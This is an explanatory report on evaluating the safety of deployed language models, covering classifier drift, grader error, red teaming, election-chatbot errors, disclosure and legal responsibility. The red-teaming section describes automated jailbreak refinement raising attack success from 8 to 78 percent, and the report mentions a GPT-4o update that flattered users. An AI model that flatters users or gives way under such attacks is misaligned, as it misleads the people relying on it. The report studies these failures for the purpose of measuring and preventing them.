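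Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without numbering the versions. Pozzobon and three colleagues measured the effect in 2023 by rescoring old text. About 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, although its output was the same. A team that compared a new method's score in 2023 with the figure published in 2020 could have reported a 17 percent improvement even if the method had no effect.

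HELM had the same problem because it added models at different times. When the researchers rescored the output of all 37 models on a single date, the ranking changed, even though HELM had been running for only about six months. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 34th least toxic to 23rd.

Retraining was reasonable, because slurs and coded insults change and a fixed classifier would slowly get worse. But Jigsaw could have kept the old versions available under their own version numbers, so that researchers could choose between an up-to-date score and one comparable with earlier scores.

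Some researchers also used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model. If the classifier wrongly treats African American English as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, and the model then scores better because it doesn't produce the dialect. Researchers could detect this error by testing with a different grader, but not by repeating the test with Perspective.

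Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as a reason and offers no direct help with moving to another. After that, nobody can use it to rescore an old dataset or check a published result. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores for comparison, but not to score new text.

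### What has replaced Perspective

Nothing has fully replaced it. Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor. The five technical requirements are numbered versions, a stated limit to what the tool measures, separate results for each language, attention to who is speaking to whom, and scores that reflect how far people agree. The five governance requirements are independence from the companies whose models the tool grades, openness to inspection, a definition worked out with people affected by abuse, regular audits, and funding that does not depend on any one backer.

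Each existing alternative has drawbacks. Detoxify, the most popular open one, was trained on Jigsaw's own datasets and covers only seven languages. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the model name users call always points to the latest version, so the model could again change without users knowing. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download, use whatever definition of harm is written in the prompt. This makes them flexible, but teams using different prompts measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier offers both numbered versions and a clear statement of what it measures.

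Hartmann and colleagues present MLCommons as a model for some of the governance, since it is a nonprofit with many members and took over another benchmark, Dynabench, from Meta in 2022. But they disagree with MLCommons about openness. MLCommons keeps the details of AILuminate's grader secret because a model's maker could otherwise use the grader as a filter and get a perfect score for a model that isn't perfectly safe. Hartmann and colleagues want open weights and training data so that outsiders can trace biases. Both concerns are reasonable, and letting independent auditors inspect a secret grader and publish its error rates would partly address them.

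A downloadable classifier is probably the practical choice for the office. The office can keep one copy, with the exact prompt and settings, and use it for every comparison. This makes the scores repeatable, but the office still has to check them against replies that people have graded.

### When language models do the grading

Most current benchmarks need a grader to read thousands of open-ended replies, and the grader is usually a language model. These graders vary a lot in how often they agree with people. Yu and colleagues used one to judge replies to teenagers with mental health problems, and it agreed with an expert on 77 percent of 30 items. With so few items, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59 to 88 percent. Most disagreements arose where the expert had inferred something that nobody in the conversation had said outright, which is worrying because people often only hint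 at mental health problems.

People don't always agree either. Nine reviewers who marked 40 replies for Maple and colleagues agreed more on whether a reply violated the standard than on why. Their reliability, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for violation, 0.63 for enablement and 0.54 for legitimization.

A grader may also favour models from its own developer, so AILuminate combines several graders. Maple and colleagues add that a grader's errors may vary with the length and format of a reply. If they do, a model that writes long replies and one that writes short ones could get different scores even when they are equally safe.

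Even errors that affect every model equally can distort a comparison. If *p* is the true share of violating replies, *m* the share of those that the grader misses, and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose the grader misses 16 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of acceptable responses. A reference system with a true violation rate of 1 percent would then have a measured rate of 5.8 percent, and a model with a true rate of 4 percent would have a measured rate of 8.2 percent. The model violates the standard four times as often as the reference, which should earn it a Poor on AILuminate's scale, but it gets a Good because its measured rate is only 1.4 times the reference's. Wrong flags pull every ratio towards 1, and they matter most when true violations are rare. This example suggests that a bias can change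 the grades even when it affects the reference too, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that a shared bias has little effect on them.

The office can correct for this if it knows the error rates:

*p* = (measured rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

For the second model, that gives (0.082 − 0.05)/0.79, or about 4 percent. But the error rates have to be measured on the same kind of replies as the score. Maple and colleagues tested their grader on replies to jailbreaks, which are especially hard to judge, and found that it missed 16.4 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe replies. A grader with those error rates would flag at least 37.9 percent of any large batch. In the benchmark itself, it flagged 11.1 percent of replies to plain prompts and 18.7 percent of replies to jailbreaks, so it must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of safe replies there than in the test.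 The replies in the test came from a partly different set of models and prompts. An office that used a published error rate could correct its score in the wrong direction. It would do better to have caseworkers grade a few hundred of its own assistant's replies.

### What red teaming can show

A benchmark can only find failures that somebody thought to write a prompt for. Red teaming is more open-ended, because testers can follow up on an odd reply and change their approach as they learn. In 2025, Microsoft's red team published its lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. It treats the two as different activities because benchmarks measure harms that researchers already recognise, while red teamers examine one product in its setting and may find harms nobody has listed. The team also stresses human judgement, for instance about specialist subjects and other cultures. At the benefits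 office, a tester who has claimed food aid might think to ask about a shared custody arrangement, which a security specialist probably wouldn't.

A single successful attempt proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens, because the testers chose their questions to cause it. If they make 300 attempts and 12 succeed, the office can't conclude that 4 percent of claimants will get a harmful reply. If no attempt succeeds, the assistant may still be unsafe, since the testers may have lacked time, skill or the right language.

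Results also depend heavily on the attacker's effort. In an exploratory study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used a program that repeatedly refined its attacks, raising their success rate from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on another. A red team's results are therefore hard to compare with anyone else's unless the team reports how long it spent and what it tried.

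Once a red team finds that the assistant mishandles shared custody, the office can turn the finding into a test and repeat it after the fix. It could do the same with claimants' confusion over deadlines.

### Whether scores predict failures in use

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by hand to see what each one measures. They describe their counts as indicative.

| Feature | Benchmarks, out of 210 |
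|---|---|
| Test only known risks with preset triggers | 170 |
| Rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Use isolated, single exchanges | 143 |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 |
| Document their own blind spots | 72 |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 |
| Give a principled reason for those levels | 14 |

A pass-or-fail rate counts a rude reply and a dangerous one as equal failures. It also doesn't reflect how often real users make the requests being tested. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a topic by the share of real requests about that topic. Say a model fails on 2 percent of prompts about self-harm and 10 percent of prompts asking for insults. If one request in 10,000 concerns self-harm and one in 100 asks for an insult, a million requests produce about 2 self-harm failures and 1,000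 insult failures. Someone still has to decide how many insults are as bad as one harmful reply to a person in danger.

Estimating damage from failure rates requires still more assumptions. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform each year. They multiplied a benchmark failure rate of 0.6 percent by four numbers that did not come from the benchmark: a 1 percent share of relevant requests, a 0.2 percent chance of legal action, 3.6 million requests and damages of about $31,600. The result is around $13,600, though they claim only that the cost is on the order of $10,000.

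Their estimates for teenagers show that two models with the same failure rate can differ greatly in potential harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 percent of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing between the two models would care about the failure rate, while a public health agency would care about the burden.

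These are projections, and none of them compares a model's score with harm that people went on to suffer. The limited evidence available gives reason for caution. The GPT-4o update that flattered users did well on OpenAI's fixed tests before release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AILuminate rated several leading models Good or Very Good under normal conditions, but that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. Neither case shows that scores are useless, since a model with a Poor grade might well have done more damage. Nobody seems to have collected the data needed to find out.

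The benefits office can check whether test scores predict harm more easily than most benchmark designers can, because it knows what happened to its claimants. It could score 1,000 conversations, wait three months, and check which claimants had lost aid after following a wrong answer. Suppose the test flagged 100 conversations, and 6 of them led to a loss of aid, as did 9 of the other 900. A flagged conversation would then be six times as likely to end in harm, so the score would have some predictive value. But the test would have missed 9 of the 15 people who lost their aid.

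## Who should prevent harm, the model's maker or the product's builder?

Suppose the office runs that check and finds 15 claimants who lost food aid after a wrong answer. It could correct its manual, add a filter, or ask the maker to improve the model. Each repair costs somebody money, so the office and the maker each have a reason to think the other should act.

The argument for the maker is that only it can change the training data and, for most commercial models, the original weights. A correction to either reaches every product built on the model. If 500 builders each have to filter out the same fault, they will do it unevenly, and some won't do it at all. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, give the example of sexual images of children. Training data and safety training determine whether a model can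 produce them, but people may generate them anywhere the model is available.

The main argument for making the builder responsible is that it knows how its product will be used. The benefits office knows that its users are claimants acting on a deadline, and it knows which state's rules apply. The maker knows none of this, and if it made the model cautious enough for every possible product, the model would refuse many harmless requests. The builder also decides to launch the product, and saves or earns money from it.

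### What each can see and change

Going through the development cycle stage by stage shows how little the two overlap.

| Stage | The maker | The builder |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering data | Chooses the sources and the filters | Usually can't see the data |
| Pretraining | Sets the method and can test the model along the way | Has no part in it |
| Post-training | Teaches the model when to refuse and when to admit doubt | Can sometimes train it further on its own examples |
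| Integration | Can offer filters and advice, but rarely sees the finished product | Writes the instructions, supplies the manual and designs the page |
| Release | Decides who may buy access, and on what terms | Decides whether claimants get the product at all |
| Monitoring | Sees how people use its own apps, and less of what happens in other products | Sees complaints and corrections, and can find out what happened to a claim |

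Retraining by a builder can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the builder doesn't intend it.

The split in responsibility between maker and builder does the most damage to monitoring, because the maker can see many conversations but few consequences. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.5 percent of American conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share had passed 5 percent by Election Day. These figures help in deciding what to test, but they leave out the products that other companies have built on Claude, and a conversation log doesn't show whether a user then went to the wrong polling place.

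### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

A test of chatbots before those elections led to a dispute over this division of responsibility. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October, 14 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

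Voter questions about logistics seem to have been unusually hard. *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage by The Stochastic Parrot, gives an error rate of 5.1 percent for all the voter questions in the same study. ISD points out that election procedures differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next.

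Anthropic replied that part of the test went through its developer interface, which builders use to send requests to a model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there. The nonprofit answered that it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, given how it had set up its protections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes training Claude to treat political views even-handedly, and that training applies wherever the model is used. However, the banner that sends voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide, and Anthropic's standing instructions on neutrality appear on Claude.ai. Claude can look up current information only when web search is on. A builder that connects to the model directly has to provide its own banner, instructions and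 search.

If the missing safeguards do explain the errors, people who used Claude.ai were safer than the test suggested. But the benefits office would lack those safeguards too, because it buys access through the developer interface, which the testers also used. Many other products built this way could have the same weakness. A maker that relies on this defence ought to tell builders which protections exist only in its own app and how to reproduce them.

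If the nonprofit is right that the web version did about as badly, the safeguards on Claude.ai did little for these questions. Anthropic couldn't then pass the duty to a builder, because it is the builder of Claude.ai. Its own tests might not have revealed the problem. In Anthropic's evaluation, two Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of more than 600 questions about the midterms, but these figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

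Comparing error rates for the same questions on both interfaces would resolve much of the disagreement. Suppose 33 of 100 answers were wrong on the developer interface. If 30 were wrong on the web, the safeguards would have prevented about three errors, and if five were wrong, about 28. Timing could also matter, because some of the answers may predate a change to Anthropic's chatbot. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in mid-October that it would add official voting information from Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote.

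The results for the other chatbots also suggest that the product matters. Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models for Copilot, yet Copilot's error rate was more than twice ChatGPT's. The two may have used different models in October, so this isn't proof.

### The same argument in 2024

The dispute had come up before. In *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, Burke (2024) described a workshop where election officials and AI researchers questioned five models through developer interfaces. They rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California.

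A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they didn't exactly match what a person would see in a chatbot. He said developers should read the company's guide to using its model responsibly, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections. A maker that expects builders to prevent a harm should at least know whether it has warned them about that harm.

The testers defended their method in a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024). They accepted that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web versions, but noted that chatbots and other AI services rely on these interfaces. Both kinds of test are worth running, because a web test shows what the public gets from the maker's own product, while a test through the developer interface is closer to what a builder starts with.

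A builder who knows the task can add much to that starting point. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide that drew its answers from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American politics. In an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide rated it accurate and unbiased. These ratings measure trust better than accuracy, because people who need a voter guide are unlikely to know the right answers already.

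Some improvements need no change to the model. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. A builder could show a link to that site under every answer about voting.

### What makers disclose

A builder can fill a gap only if it knows the gap exists. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much makers tell the public about their leading models. It has 100 one-point indicators, such as whether a maker discloses the mix of languages in its training data.

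The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. Each company could then dispute its scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

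The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows the results for the index's three parts.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, computing power and other inputs | 34 | 9.2 | 0 | 34 |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 | 5 | 28 |
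| Use, policies and effects after release | 36 | 17.8 | 7 | 33 |

Makers disclosed least about the inputs to their models, such as training data and computing power, and about how people use the models and what the effects are. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs, and Mistral and Midjourney scored none. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

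The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before it fell. The years are not directly comparable, because the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and made some of the rest stricter. Half as many companies sent in reports as in 2024, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Still, some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

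A high score means that a maker discloses a lot, not that its model is safe. A company could earn the points by publishing a complete account of a terrible dataset. But a builder could at least read that account and choose another model.

### What a builder needs and can't get

The benefits office needs to know how much Haitian Creole the model learned from, how recent the training data are, and how often the model makes mistakes in each language the office serves. Without a datasheet or something like it, the office has to find the model's weak spots by testing, and it will miss some. It doesn't need most of what the index covers, such as the maker's organisation chart or water consumption.

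Published scores are also unreliable if the model trained on the test questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Makers often gave too little detail about their evaluations for outsiders to repeat them.

A maker might also replace the model after an office has tested its assistant for three months and launched it. An office that doesn't know about the change has no reason to repeat its tests. The index therefore covers whether makers publish a log of changes and a policy for retiring old versions, and whether they disclose when customers receive a compressed copy of the model, which costs less to run but may answer differently.

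Finally, the office would benefit from hearing about failures in other products. If a housing charity in another state has already found that the model confuses calendar days with working days, the office shouldn't have to learn it from a claimant. Incident databases miss most such errors, and builders rarely publish them. The maker is best placed to collect reports of them and warn other builders.

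Experts tend to favour this sort of sharing. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that makers could take. Between 70 and 91 percent, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For outside audits before release, the range was 62 to 87 percent. The survey collected opinions, which don't show that the measures work, and only about 8 percent of the experts came from industry.

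The office also has to tell the maker about faults. To protect claimants' privacy, it could send a short description of each fault with a made-up example in place of the claimant's message.

### When every product fails the same person

Products that share a model can together cause a kind of harm that no single builder can see. Suppose a claimant gets a wrong answer from the office's assistant, then asks a charity's chatbot and a commercial app. If all three use the same model, she may get the same wrong answer three times and reasonably conclude that it is true.

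Researchers call reliance on one algorithm across a field "algorithmic monoculture". It can lead to outcome homogenization, in which separate systems make the same decision about the same person. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of an applicant whom every bank rejects because they all assess credit the same way. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave society worse off, even when it is better than any alternative, because its users all make the same mistakes.

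A small calculation shows what changes. Say two products each mislead 50 of the same 1,000 claimants.

| | Misled by both products | Misled by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 2 or 3 | 97 or 98 |
| Identical errors | 50 | 50 |

When two products make identical errors, fewer people encounter an error, but those who do can't avoid it by switching to the other product. The number misled by both products is 20 times what it would be by chance. Bommasani and colleagues used a ratio of this kind in a 2022 study, *Picking on the Same Person?*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites that study to support the idea that shared components lead systems to exclude the same individuals. The 2022 study's evidence was stronger for shared training data than for shared foundation models. Results for shared models were mixed and depended on how builders had adapted the model, so a builder's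 choices can reduce the overlap.

Buying a model from a different maker doesn't guarantee that its errors will be different. At the 2024 workshop that Burke described, four of the five chatbots, whose models came from different companies, wrongly said that voters in Nevada had to register weeks before Election Day, although the state had allowed same-day registration since 2019. The most likely explanation is that the models had learned from many of the same old web pages.

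Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about monoculture excluding people is overstated. Raghavan helped start the debate with the 2021 paper. Their main example is hiring. If three people apply for two jobs, one will end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A shared algorithm may change who is left out, but it doesn't increase the number of people left out. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm is responsible.

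The argument about numbers works for jobs but not for food aid, because food aid has no fixed number of places and everyone who meets the rules is entitled to it. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every employer hired anyone above a fixed score, a person would have a better chance of being hired with several different algorithms than with one. Food aid is closer to that case. A claimant misled by one product could still get aid if another gives her the right answer, but she loses that chance if both products have the same fault.

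Their point about correction applies and strengthens the case for having the maker prevent harm. But the maker has to learn that the fault exists, and each builder may have seen only a few complaints that look like isolated incidents.

### How the law divides the duty

The European Union has gone furthest in placing duties on makers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the maker of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, tell builders what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Makers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and makers of models already on sale before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to fine makers on 2 August 2026.

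The law can treat a builder who modifies a model as a maker, but only for the modification. Commission guidelines from July 2025 set a rough threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original model. An office that retrains a large model on a few thousand past enquiries would use far less.

Under EU law, builders and users have separate duties when a product is "high-risk". This category includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for benefits. An assistant that recommends a decision would probably count as high-risk, but one that only explains the rules might not. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

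Elsewhere, legal duties fall mostly on those who deploy, buy or host AI. Schwab and colleagues found this when they mapped the rules in 20 jurisdictions that have no leading developer of their own, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU none placed a binding duty on makers to evaluate their models. Regulating local organizations is understandable, since a government can inspect them more easily than a laboratory on another continent. But such rules often take effect only after someone has used a system harmfully, and they can make an organization responsible for faults it can neither see nor fix.

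That study did not cover the United States. California's 2025 law on frontier models does place duties on makers, but it concerns catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, which would not include a wrong deadline for food aid.

Courts have so far been most willing to hold the company that offers the product responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on Air Canada's website had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found the airline negligent and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts.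 The conversation took place in 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a foundation model.

A later American case raised the question of whether a supplier can also be liable. A mother sued the companion app Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

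In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, also ordered seven of these companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, especially for effects on children. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency has since demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither inquiry means that a company broke the law, but both may push makers to keep better records of what they knew and whom they told.

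None of this helps much when a benefits assistant misleads someone. She can appeal if the office refuses her claim, but if she never applies because the assistant told her she didn't qualify, she has no decision to appeal.

The office can close part of the gap through its contract with the maker. It could ask for 30 days' notice before the model changes, test results for each language it serves, a list of safeguards inactive on the developer interface, and a named contact who must respond to error reports. In return, it could promise to report the faults it finds and repeat its tests after every change. One county office has little bargaining power over a company that sells worldwide, but a group of states buying together would have more.
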